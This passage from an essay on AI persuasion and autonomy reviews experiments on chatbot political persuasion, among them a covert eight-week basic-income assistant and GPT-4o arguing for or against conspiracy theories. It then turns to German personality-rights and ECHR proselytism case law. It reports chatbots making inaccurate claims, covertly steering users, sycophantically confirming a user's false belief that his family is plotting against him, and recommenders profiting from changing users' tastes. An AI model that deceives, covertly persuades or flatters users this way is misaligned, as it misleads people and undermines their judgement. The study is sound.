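Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked the chatbots' claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of changes, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

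The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones, Waldron reports. If so, a developer could remove many falsehoods without making the chatbot much less persuasive. But the developer would have to choose to do this, because users mostly can't tell when they are given false claims and so won't demand it. In the experiments with expert humans, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

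In all three countries where Lin and colleagues ran election experiments, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts.

### Eight weeks in ordinary use

These experiments paid people to have a conversation that most of them would never have started. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. The other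 participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1 percent of votes, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent.

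The covert assistant had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to get people talking about economics. Users who did see one changed little, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Timing may also explain some of the gap between the open and covert effects, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert remarks could be weeks old by the time their effect was measured. The covert assistant's users were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

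This is good evidence against the fear that a company could swing an election by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers kept the assistant restrained and did not train it for persuasion, and a shift of 1 percent can decide a close race. For a campaign chatbot, with which a voter does spend ten minutes discussing her vote, the open conversation is a better guide, at least to the immediate effect. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. A sponsor would therefore do best to reach voters just before they vote, when others have little time to respond.

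### The same method in both directions

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. The standard model raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, and thought its arguments were better.

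A standard against only hidden psychological tricks would not cover most of this influence. The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories, the ones that debunked them and the ones that campaigned for Harris or Trump all worked mainly by offering claims as reasons. Some of the claims were lies, which a rule against deception would cover, but much of the rest looks like ordinary persuasion, which the law generally allows. A standard against any large shift in political belief would cover the sponsor's chatbot, but it would also cover the one that talks people out of believing an election was stolen.

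One could object that nobody weighs 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are persuasion, but the third is closer to manipulation, because it would work however bad the claims were. It might also fail Christman's condition that nothing should inhibit a person's reflection. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but researchers could find out by adding irrelevant claims to some conversations and seeing whether people are still persuaded.

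### Accuracy and disclosure

Accuracy is the most promising way to tell acceptable from unacceptable persuasion, and an auditor can check it before a chatbot is released. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, about two thirds less than without that instruction. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. In some conversations, the chatbot began by presenting true facts in support of a theory and ended up arguing against it.

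But about nine in ten of the theories were false, so the facts were mostly on one side. On a question like basic income, many true points support each side, so a sponsored chatbot could follow the rule and remain nearly as persuasive. A chatbot can also mislead with true statements by leaving out their context. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations in favour of a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points. The chatbot in the campaign case, whose facts were mostly accurate, would probably satisfy the rule.

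Disclosure would catch it, because the sponsor concealed its role. It is less clear whether disclosure would have changed the voter's mind. Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI system would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and it persuaded them anyway. Knowing who is behind a chatbot may matter more than knowing that it is a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics among people who perceived it as politically biased. That experiment dealt with a reputation for bias rather than a paying sponsor. It also shows a drawback, since distrust makes people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

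Still, a disclosure rule can be worthwhile even if voters are persuaded anyway. A voter who knows that a campaign paid for what she is reading can treat it as one side's case and look elsewhere for what it omits. If it still persuades her, she has at least had a fair chance to judge it for herself.

The policy brief *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (CETEP, 2026) proposes a definition of manipulation that covers both features. It would extend the term to "careless influence", which is influence that pursues a goal without regard for whether it gives people reasons, and with disregard for truthfulness, transparency and due care. This would cover a chatbot whose developer trained it to maximise persuasion without checking its claims, even if nobody meant to deceive. The campaign chatbot gave reasons and was mostly truthful but wasn't transparent, so classifying it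 as manipulative would depend on whether a lack of transparency is enough on its own.

### One source and no opponent

A single model can talk to millions of people at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that this could concentrate influence among rich campaigns, or among the companies that decide which positions their models argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with better-funded rivals.

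No experiment has measured what happens when one chatbot reaches a whole electorate. The number of people a chatbot reaches is also a poor test of whether a particular conversation was legitimate. The voter's ten-minute conversation is the same whether the chatbot talked only to her or to ten million people, and a chatbot that corrects false beliefs could reach just as many. But mistakes can do more harm at scale, because a single model can repeat the same slant to everyone, while a thousand canvassers get different things wrong. This is a reason to check widely used systems more strictly, whatever test of legitimacy is used.

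The lack of anyone arguing the other side is easier to connect to the evidence. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the election and British experiments, Argyle points out that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for a conspiracy theory, and then a second chatbot told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. This reply lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

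A rival campaign can answer a television advertisement, but it could rarely make this kind of correction because it can't see private chats and doesn't know who has had them. The people running the experiment also made their correction immediately, and it dealt with falsehoods. A voter who has heard a one-sided selection of true facts needs to hear the other side's case, which an adviser paid by the first side is unlikely to volunteer.

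A one-sided chatbot isn't always objectionable just because nobody argues the other side. When GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories, the believers had already made their own case, and the evidence mostly settled the matter. A missing reply matters much more on taxes or candidates, where informed people disagree. Someone would have to decide which questions are open in this way, and a chatbot's sponsor has an obvious interest in that decision. But a developer could at least test whether a campaign chatbot explains the opposing case fairly when a voter asks, and could have it offer to do so before the conversation ends.

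## The German right to the free development of personality

If the woman in the feed case or the voter in the campaign case sued the companies in Germany, the constitution, known as the Basic Law, would partly determine what they could demand. Article 1(1) makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 2(1) gives every person a right to "free development of his personality", as translated in *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The right ends where using it would violate the rights of others, the constitutional order or the moral law.

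Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reads Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, on its own, as protecting a general freedom of action. Read together with the dignity clause, the article gives people a general right of personality, which is narrower but harder for the state to restrict, as Brüggen and Towfigh explain in *Allgemeines Persönlichkeitsrecht 2.0*. Judges developed this right case by case, and the court has never defined it completely. In 2019 the court described the right's aim as securing the basic conditions in which people can develop and protect their individuality in a self-determined way. The court has mostly applied the right to more specific problems than a system that changes what people want, though the stated aim sounds broad enough to cover one.

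### The census judgment of 1983

In 1982 the West German parliament passed a law for a national census. Residents had to answer questions about their religion, education, work, housing and commute, or pay a fine. The law also let officials check the answers against local population registers and pass individual records, without names, to other authorities. Several citizens challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on their challenge in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*.

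The court began by noting that computers now allowed authorities to store facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them into a nearly complete profile that the person could not check. It reasoned that self-determination requires the freedom to decide what to do and to act on the decision. People who can't tell what others know about them are less able to plan and decide freely. Someone who fears that unusual behaviour will be recorded will tend to avoid it and may, for instance, stay away from a demonstration. The court thought this harms democracy as well as the individual, because democracy depends on citizens who take part.

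The court derived from this a right to informational self-determination, which in principle lets people decide who may have data about them and for what purpose. According to the German association of data protection officers (BvD, 2023), Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues had already used the term in a 1971 expert report.

The court allowed most of the census, on condition that parliament added safeguards, but struck down the rules on checking registers and passing records to other authorities. It also held that no personal data are insignificant any longer, because their importance depends on what someone can link them to and use them for. If the state compels people to hand over data that identify them, a law must state the purpose precisely, and officials may not store the data for purposes they have not yet decided. The court relaxed this rule for statistics, because nobody can fully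 predict how they will be used.

This reasoning about data also applies to a video feed. The few seconds that a viewer lingers on one clip are trivial, but six months of such pauses can show a company what makes her angry. The court was worried about a different harm, though, which was that people who feel watched would suppress something they already want to do. The woman in the feed case watches whatever she likes, but her tastes change as she watches. If the company told her exactly what it knew about her, it would remove the uncertainty that troubled the court in 1983, but it would still gain by changing her tastes.

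### A murder report that stayed online

The leading modern decision is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten I* (2019). In 1981 a man shot two people dead on a yacht, and in 1982 a court sentenced him to life in prison. The magazine *Der Spiegel* named him in three articles. In 1999 the magazine's online company put the articles in a free archive, and they came up among the top results in searches for his name. He left prison in 2002, found out about the articles in 2009, and sued to stop the company from publishing his surname in connection with the crime.

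The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled against him in 2012 because it gave more weight to press freedom and to the public's interest in a notable trial. The Constitutional Court unanimously reversed that judgment and sent the case back. It accepted that the original reports were lawful, but held that the civil court had given too little weight to the fact that more than 30 years had passed and to the effect of name searches on a man trying to make new acquaintances. It also held that the civil court should have considered solutions between deleting the name and leaving everything as it was. For example, the publisher could keep the full articles online but arrange the archive so that people would find them by searching for the crime but generally not by searching for his name.

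The court said that time matters because freedom involves "forming, developing and changing" one's beliefs and behaviour in interaction with others. People therefore need a chance to leave their past opinions, statements and actions behind. This reasoning could support a user who wants to clear her profile because her feed still reflects her interests from last year. But the court was concerned with what other people would find out about the man, and a feed normally shows a user's past only to her.

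The order also puts the burden of starting the process on the injured person. A publisher may assume that a lawful article can stay in its archive until someone tells it specifically how the article harms them. This makes sense for a press archive, since the publisher can't follow the later life of everyone it has named. It would work badly for an AI assistant, because a user who is delighted with the assistant is unlikely to complain of harm.

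### How a right against the state reaches companies

Basic rights bind parliament, the administration and the courts. The man was suing a private publisher under the Civil Code, so he could not directly accuse it of violating the constitution. His right still counted because of a doctrine called indirect horizontal effect. Because courts are part of the state, they have to respect the basic rights of both sides when they interpret private law, especially its vaguer terms.

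This is weaker than protection against the state. The state must justify each step in handling a citizen's data, and she doesn't have to justify her freedom. Between private parties, both sides have rights. The publisher could rely on freedom of the press, and a company that processes data can rely on its freedom to use information for its own purposes, and even to change those purposes. Courts therefore try to give effect to both sides' rights as far as possible.

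The Federal Constitutional Court listed four factors that may affect the balance: whether a person can avoid the situation, how unequal the parties are, how important the service is to society, and whether one party holds a position of social power. These are useful because a judge can assess them from evidence about the company and its market without having to work out what the user truly wants.

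The court then observed that private companies that run on personal data, which often have strong market positions, increasingly provide basic services, help to form public opinion, and give or deny people opportunities. Anyone who refuses to give them data risks exclusion from those services. The companies can also recombine the data in unforeseen ways "by means of incomprehensible algorithms", which may leave people extensively dependent. The court saw major risks to the development of personality in this, and said that informational self-determination serves to counteract them.

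Basic rights may bind a firm as strictly as they bind the state, or almost as strictly, when the firm is so dominant that its position resembles the state's or when it provides the framework for public communication. Courts might then require the firm to tie its use of data to a specific purpose, particularly in combination with consent.

These remarks did not decide the case. The man was complaining about press articles that anyone, including him, could read, not about hidden processing of his data. The court therefore applied the part of the right of personality that protects people against damaging statements about them, and held that informational self-determination was "not relevant here". A lawyer could cite the passage on algorithms as a sign of how the court thinks, but not as a ruling that a feed violated anyone's rights. In its headnotes, the official summary of the main points,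 the court said that informational self-determination can affect relations between private parties, but it did not mention the algorithms.

EU law may further limit the use of the order. The court applied the Basic Law because EU law lets each member state decide how to reconcile data protection with press freedom. A commercial feed has no such exemption, and most of the rules on its use of data come directly from the EU. Where those rules leave Germany no room to decide, judges would apply the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data. The German case law would then be persuasive at best.

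Civil courts have nevertheless used private law to control a large platform. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held Facebook's terms on deleting posts and blocking accounts ineffective. Etteldorf (2021) reports in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* that the main defect was Facebook's failure to commit to telling users what it was doing, giving reasons, and letting them respond and ask for a new decision. Lutzi (2021) points out in *Der Beitrag des Zivilrechts zum Grundrechtsschutz auf Online-Plattformen* that lower courts had for some years been reviewing platforms' standard terms for unfair disadvantage to users, taking basic rights into account. Because millions of users accept the same terms, such a ruling can affect many people outside the lawsuit. But these cases concerned what users may post, and no one had asked the courts to decide how a feed may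 influence its users' tastes.

### Humanistic personalization

In *Beyond Our Behavior*, Greene and Shmueli (2020), two information systems researchers in Taiwan, make the most direct attempt to apply the right of personality to recommenders. They work mainly with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018, and trace its values to the census judgment. BvD also regards that judgment as one origin of the GDPR's principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency.

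Greene and Shmueli object that recommenders represent behaviour and leave out the person. A system that takes ten measurements of a user represents her as a point in a ten-dimensional space, then recommends what users at nearby points have liked. It doesn't distinguish between a click she made after some thought, one she made out of habit, and one she made because the designer had put the button under her thumb. It treats a search for how to get a "six pack" in 30 days and a search for how to help end human suffering alike, as requests for information. Greene and Shmueli argue that taking people seriously would mean giving more weight to their conscious choices than to their reflexes.

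They find support for this in three parts of the GDPR. The first is consent. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, has said that scrolling or swiping through a page never counts as consent, since it is hard to distinguish from other activity. The second is profiling, which includes automated processing that predicts someone's preferences or interests, and so covers personalised recommendation. The third is Article 22, which gives people a right to have a human intervene in certain automated decisions and to contest the result. Users can also see, correct and delete their data or take it elsewhere, and seeing it may show them how the company views them.

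This reading is more convincing about the GDPR's values than about what users can demand. Consent is only one of six legal grounds on which a company may process data. Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Greene and Shmueli suggest that recommending jobs or romantic partners might qualify, but recommending one angry video almost certainly would not. Six months of such videos might affect someone more than a job advertisement, but there is no single decision for that person to contest.

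Greene and Shmueli's own standard is "narrative accuracy". People understand themselves partly through the stories they tell about their lives, in which events have reasons and some choices matter more than others. A recommender is narratively accurate to the extent that both its data and its recommendations fit the user's own story. If a company gives users a button for rejecting bad recommendations and then ignores their clicks, it wrongs them by giving too little credit to what they say about themselves. It can also wrong them by recording their actions only in categories that its engineers chose. One remedy is for the app to tell a user what it recorded and ask whether she meant something else by it.

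The obvious objection is that the system can influence the story too. By June, the woman in the feed case may say that cooking videos were a phase and that she is now politically engaged. Her angry clips fit that story, so her feed is narratively accurate. The man in the assistant case sees himself as someone whose family has turned on him, and an assistant that agreed would fit his story better than one that expressed doubt. Training a system to maximise narrative accuracy would create a new version of the approval problem, because it would reward the system for giving users whichever story was easiest to match.

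Greene and Shmueli recognise a related danger, that if everyone's story counts, no shared truth may be left. They draw on the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who requires a personal narrative to fit reality at least minimally and its teller to be able to explain her actions and thoughts. They also cite the communication scholar Walter Fisher, who asks whether a story is coherent and whether its reasons are sound and reflect consistent values. Schechtman's reality test would count against the man's belief in a plot, if someone could check the facts. None of these tests would detect the change in the woman's tastes. Her account may be coherent, articulate and true, because she really has become interested in politics, but it leaves out the financial interest that the feed's operator had in how her story developed.

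German law doesn't give people a right to narrative accuracy either. In 2019 the Constitutional Court held that no one may filter public information about herself to fit her self-image, because personality also develops through the free judgement of other people. That ruling concerned public communication, and people have a stronger case against a company's hidden profile of them. The court said that informational self-determination protects people against firms that use data in opaque ways to attribute traits or profiles to them. But even there it promised them substantial influence over the profile, not the final word. This seems right, since a developer should take a user's account of herself seriously as evidence, but that account can still be wrong.

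The paper reports no experiment, so we don't know whether people would answer such questions carefully or how their answers would affect recommendations. The paper accepts that accuracy and profits might fall. It would also help to ask users where they want the feed to lead, not only what they meant by past clicks.

### Where the GDPR falls short

Three years later, Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, were much less confident in the GDPR. They examined recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, the kind that can gain by changing users' tastes, and found difficulties with most of the safeguards that the earlier paper had relied on:

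| Safeguard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Human review of automated decisions | The system keeps changing as it runs, so people may be able to review its decisions only after the harm |
| A purpose stated before collection | The system tries some actions at random, and the company can reuse old records to train it for new tasks |
| Consent | The company can often rely on a contract or its "legitimate interest" instead |
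| Access to and correction of personal data | It is unclear whether a user's sequence of interactions counts as personal data |
| Assessment of risks before processing | The company does not have to publish the assessment |

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so a viewing log attached to someone's account almost certainly qualifies. It is more reasonable to doubt that the definition covers what a trained model has learned from millions of logs, since that information no longer belongs to any one user and a user can't easily inspect or correct it.

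Random exploration doesn't necessarily stop a company from meeting the requirement to state a purpose either. Suppose a feed picks one video in twenty at random to learn how viewers react. The company can't predict which video a user will get, but it can say why it is experimenting. But companies may describe their purposes too broadly. Greene and colleagues point out that a user may consent to her data being used to improve the algorithm, and that the improvement may consist of learning to manipulate her. "Personalising your feed" is similarly broad, and could mean changing a user's tastes as well as finding videos that match them.

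A stricter rule could separate those two purposes by requiring the company to say whether it uses a person's data only to predict her preferences or also to profit from changing them. A company that chose only prediction could support its claim by training the recommender with a path-specific objective, which excludes rewards that come from changing her tastes. An auditor could then inspect the training method. The 2019 order offers some support for such a rule, at least for dominant firms, since it says that the constitution may require strict limits on the purposes for which data is used.

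The hardest problem is balancing competing rights. The EU Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, and a platform can argue that personalisation is its business. Greene and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh profit against the right to develop one's personality in a principled way. They expected the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, might deal better with manipulation. The four considerations from the German case law are at least a start, because they cover the firm's power and the user's alternatives.

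### Applying the doctrine to the test cases

In the feed case, the considerations mostly favour the woman. The company has her complete viewing log and a model of what people like her will watch, and she has neither. If the feed is a major source of political content, its social importance also counts in her favour. She could delete the app, which weakens her claim, but less so if her friends and the local news are all on it. She would have a good argument against a dominant platform that she should be able to learn how it profiles her, correct the profile and limit what the company may do with her log, but a much weaker argument against a small video app.

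She would find it harder to claim that the company should not have changed her tastes at all. She chose each clip and says she likes them, and the people who made them have freedom of expression. The court would also have to explain why her earlier interest in cooking deserved protection from her later interest in politics, and it would find no guidance on that in the case law.

The doctrine helps less in the assistant case. The man told the assistant about his family himself, so he broadly knows what information it has. He could ask the developer to delete a stored note that his relatives are against him, and this might help, since memory can increase sycophancy. But he has no reason to ask, and deletion would not stop the assistant from agreeing with him the next day. The assistant harms him by repeatedly confirming a belief that he has no good reason to hold.

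His sister might have the more familiar claim. If the assistant falsely tells him that she is plotting against him, it makes a damaging statement about her, and the right of personality has long protected reputation. A court might answer that a private chat barely affects her public image. Still, it is odd that German law has a well-developed test for statements about the sister but no equivalent for the conversation's effect on her brother's judgement.

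In the campaign case, the 1983 court would have recognised why the missing sponsor matters. It warned that people can't decide freely without knowing what the people they communicate with already know about them. The voter is discussing her political views with an organisation she can't identify, and she can't tell who will keep the transcript, so she has a plausible complaint about data. The sponsor could meet that complaint by storing nothing, and would lose little, since personal details hardly make a chatbot more persuasive. The persuasion itself would have strong protection. Article 5 of the Basic Law covers the spreading of opinions and facts in any form, and the court treats true statements as generally permissible even when they hurt the person they describe.

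### Protection for data and image, or for forming preferences?

The doctrine is mainly about control over data and image, as the list of recognised interests shows. Brüggen and Towfigh sort these interests into three groups. The first covers self-determination over personal data and intimate life. The second covers confidentiality, including diaries, medical records, private messages and the security of one's computer, as well as the right to know one's parentage. The third covers how a person appears to others, including their image, words, name and honour. None of the groups deals with how a person comes to want things. Brüggen and Towfigh asked whether the right needs an update for the digital age, and generally found no gaps in these groups that required courts or lawmakers to step in.

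The court can add to this list, however. In 2008 it added the right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, because people had begun to keep much of their lives on their devices and existing protections did not cover this well enough. The court could in future apply the same reasoning to systems that learn what people want and profit from changing it. It already accepts that freedom includes forming and changing one's beliefs. In a 2021 order on school closures, it went further for children, treating the development of personality as something the state must actively support.

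The court would find it hard to set a limit. It has long held that people develop their personalities among other people, so it can't recognise a right not to change. It also couldn't easily treat the forming of preferences as part of the innermost area of private life. German law traditionally allows no interference there, so a public campaign that persuaded people to give up smoking would then be unconstitutional.

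A narrower rule would stay closer to the existing cases. A dominant company would violate the right if it used data about a person, in ways she could not reasonably detect, to profit from changing what she wants. A court could examine the company's training objective and experiments without deciding which of her tastes were truly hers. The rule would cover the feed case if the company had trained its system to gain from changed tastes, but not if she drifted towards politics merely because the system kept matching what she had last watched. It would not cover the sponsored chatbot that keeps no data, and it probably would not cover the assistant either, as long as the man could see that it was agreeing with him.

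## When trying to convert someone becomes improper

The German right of personality gives people little protection against someone who openly tries to change their beliefs. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, has addressed such attempts more directly. In two cases about religious preachers whom Greek courts had convicted, it had to decide when a state may punish someone for trying to convert another person.

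### A visit to a cantor's wife

On 2 March 1986, Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman and Jehovah's Witness, and his wife visited a Mrs Kyriakaki in Sitia, Crete. He talked about peace, read to her about the Scriptures and offered her booklets. Her husband, the cantor of a local Orthodox church, told the police. She later testified that the couple had stayed for ten or fifteen minutes, that she had not understood everything they said, and that they had not influenced her beliefs.

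A law from the dictatorship of the 1930s made proselytism a crime. It covered any direct or indirect attempt to intrude on the beliefs of someone of another faith in order to undermine them, whether by inducements, fraud, or taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". The Crete Court of Appeal sentenced Kokkinakis to three months in prison, converted to a fine. The court reasoned that he had interpreted the Bible so skilfully that Mrs Kyriakaki, who had little grounding in doctrine, could not challenge him.

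In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Kokkinakis's conviction for proselytism violated his freedom of religion. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion. The court held that it also includes, in principle, a right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change would probably remain "a dead letter". The same reasoning applies to politics or taste. People can't freely change their minds if nobody may offer them an alternative, so a general rule against changing people's beliefs would harm the people it was meant to protect.

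The right does not cover what the court called improper proselytism. The court's examples, drawn from a 1956 report for the World Council of Churches, were offering material or social advantages to gain new members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. It added that improper proselytism is incompatible with respect for other people's freedom of thought, which is close to circular, since the difficulty is to say what that respect requires. The court declined to define the term in the abstract. It did not need a definition to decide the case, because the Greek courts had only repeated the statute's wording, and none of the facts they gave showed that Kokkinakis had used improper means.

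Those facts included a large gap in skill between him and his listener, so an advantage in knowledge or argument was not enough to make his visit improper. The couple had also not said that they were Jehovah's Witnesses, and Mrs Kyriakaki testified that she would not have let them in if they had. The Greek government argued that they had entered under a false pretext, but this was not enough to justify the conviction.

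### Judges who wanted a clearer line

Several judges thought the majority had put the limit in the wrong place or left it too vague. Judge Valticos, dissenting, argued that freedom of religion does not include persistent attempts to change other people's religion, and he described Kokkinakis as a practised salesman who had swooped on a naive woman. Judges Foighel and Loizou, also dissenting, thought the law punished only devious teaching. In their view, Kokkinakis had got into the house under a false pretext and abused his host's courtesy.

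Judge Pettiti agreed that Greece had violated the Convention but would have condemned the law itself. He feared the law let the state assess how weak-minded a person was in order to punish whoever had spoken to them. He would have allowed limits only where someone tries to coerce a listener or uses manipulative techniques, and he thought the majority could have defined those terms.

Judge Martens doubted that any definition would work. He argued that a state must be neutral between religions, so it has no standard for deciding which attempts at conversion are improper. He was also unsure that the law could deal with brainwashing, because it is hard to tell where intensive teaching ends and mental coercion begins (a problem that Italian and French lawmakers have also faced). He cited a 1984 study for the Dutch parliament, which had found no evidence that new sects in the Netherlands used such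 methods.

Kokkinakis's own figures, which the government did not dispute, support the worry about vague laws. Police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208 of them. Officials could misuse a vague ban on manipulative AI in the same way, by investigating mainly the chatbots whose output reflects opinions they dislike.

Martens's point about neutrality is less convincing when a law concerns how people try to convert others rather than what they say about religion. Greek courts had earlier convicted people who promised refugees cheap housing if they changed their faith. A judge can establish that someone made such an offer without deciding which faith is true.

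### The same faith preached to airmen and civilians

The European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) shows what can make ordinary preaching improper. Three officers in one unit of the Greek air force belonged to the Pentecostal Church, which teaches that all believers have a duty to spread their faith. Military courts convicted them of proselytising lower-ranking airmen and civilians. The table also includes Mrs Kyriakaki for comparison.

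| Listener | Contact | Circumstances | Could Greece punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Kyriakaki | One visit of 10 to 15 minutes | A stranger at her door | No |
| Airman Antoniadis | About 7 discussions | One of the officers commanded him | Yes |
| Airman Kokkalis | About 80 discussions | Two officers of higher rank in his unit | Yes |
| Airman Kafkas | Repeated conversations, which he said he began | One of the officers commanded him | Yes |
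| The Baïramis family and neighbours | One sermon | An officer had just calmed a delirious relative | No |
| Mrs Zounara | About five months of visits | Her marriage was breaking down | No |

The court reasoned that military rank can affect every aspect of how people deal with each other. An airman may find it hard to rebuff an officer or to walk away from a conversation the officer has started. An exchange of ideas that would be harmless among civilians can therefore become harassment or undue pressure. The court added that not every religious discussion between people of different ranks amounts to this.

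The court found no evidence that the officers had used threats or inducements. Antoniadis testified that he had felt obliged to take part because they were his superiors. Kokkalis said that they were always polite but that their approaches bothered him. Based on this testimony, the court accepted that the airmen had been under pressure, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied". It also considered the penalties mild, since the officers would not have to pay unless they reoffended within three years.

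This reasoning is helpful for AI because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the pressure. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, likewise proposes a definition of AI manipulation that leaves out intent and covers subtle, covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without her full awareness. But even a slight or gradual change can count, and few people are fully aware of everything that influences them, so the definition could include a good deal of ordinary help with writing or planning. In the airmen's case, by contrast, a judge could point to the officers' rank as well as the influence itself.

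The court's reasoning about Mrs Zounara was less persuasive. Her husband had joined the Pentecostal Church, and she sought out the officers to understand him. They urged her to join and told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. She developed psychological problems and eventually broke off contact. The court was not satisfied that her mental state called for special protection, and it took the fact that she broke off contact as a sign that the officers had not put improper pressure on her. But leaving after five months doesn't show that she wasn't under improper pressure before then. A better reason for treating her differently from the airmen is that she could stop seeing the officers without risking her job or punishment, while an airman had to go back on duty with them.

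### The convert who said he had chosen freely

Airman Kafkas is the only one of the three known to have adopted the officers' faith. He told the appeal court that he had himself approached one of the officers to ask why the man was so peaceful, and that neither officer had put pressure on him. He said he first visited the Pentecostal Church in September 1989, after leaving the air force.

His father, by contrast, said that Kafkas had stopped seeing his friends and spent long periods alone with the Bible and taped sermons. Kafkas had then returned to the Orthodox Church for a while, and said that the officers had exploited their rank and offered him leave if he promised to visit their church. When his father went on a trip, Kafkas became a Pentecostal again.

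The Greek courts sided with the father. The European Court of Human Rights deferred to them by seven votes to two and concluded that Kafkas "must have felt to a certain extent constrained", possibly even to convert. Judge van Dijk dissented on this point. He thought the presumption that an officer has pressured a subordinate should be rebuttable, and he asked why the appeal court had questioned the son's credibility but not the father's, when the father presumably disliked the conversion.

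The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, had also divided, by 23 votes to 6. Five of the six, Schermers, Rozakis and colleagues (1996), argued together in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* that a convert's own testimony should carry special weight. They accepted that a national court could still find that someone had used improper means, after carefully weighing all the evidence. Nobody had done so in this case. The appeal court had not heard the father in person, and he was repeating what he said he had heard from his son and unnamed others.

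The dispute is about whether a person's later endorsement of a change shows that the influence behind it was proper. On Frankfurt's view of autonomy, Kafkas's faith would be his own because he accepted it wholeheartedly. If a court judged the officers' conduct the same way, the most effective pressure would also be the least likely to be found improper, since its targets would defend it. But if a court distrusted converts' testimony simply because they had converted, a convert could never clear his teacher, however freely he chose. Schermers and colleagues avoid both results by counting endorsement in the influence's favour and requiring anyone who discounts it to have evidence about how the influence worked, beyond the fact that the person changed.

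It also matters when someone endorses the change. Kafkas testified in October 1992, about three years after leaving the air force, when the officers no longer had any authority over him. That makes his testimony more credible than if he had given it in the barracks. But his father's account suggests that Kafkas's faith depended on whom he was living with. An investigator studying AI could likewise ask users what they think of a change after some weeks away from the system. Their answers would tell us more than a thumbs-up during the conversation, though a break may not end all of the system's influence, since people can keep following accounts they found through a feed.

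### Four signs of improper pressure

The two judgments suggest four factors: whether the listener depends on the speaker, how hard it is for her to leave the conversation, whether she is in distress, and whether the speaker offers her something for changing her mind. The first two decided the airmen's cases. The other two come from the list in *Kokkinakis*, and the court has defined them less precisely. It considered Mrs Zounara's distress and found it insufficient.

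A judge can assess all four from testimony and documents, without deciding which belief is true or what the listener would have believed if left alone. By these standards, a cookery teacher whose pupil comes to like bitter greens has done nothing improper, but they count against a casino that offers addicts a free bet when they are about to leave.

But these judgments concern the limits of a state's power to punish. The court held that Greece could protect the airmen but did not decide whether it had to, and it imposed no duties on private companies. An AI company also isn't manifesting a religion, so it would usually defend itself by invoking freedom of expression rather than Article 9. To build a claim against a chatbot on these cases, a user would need a right that protects the listener.

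### An absolute right with unclear limits

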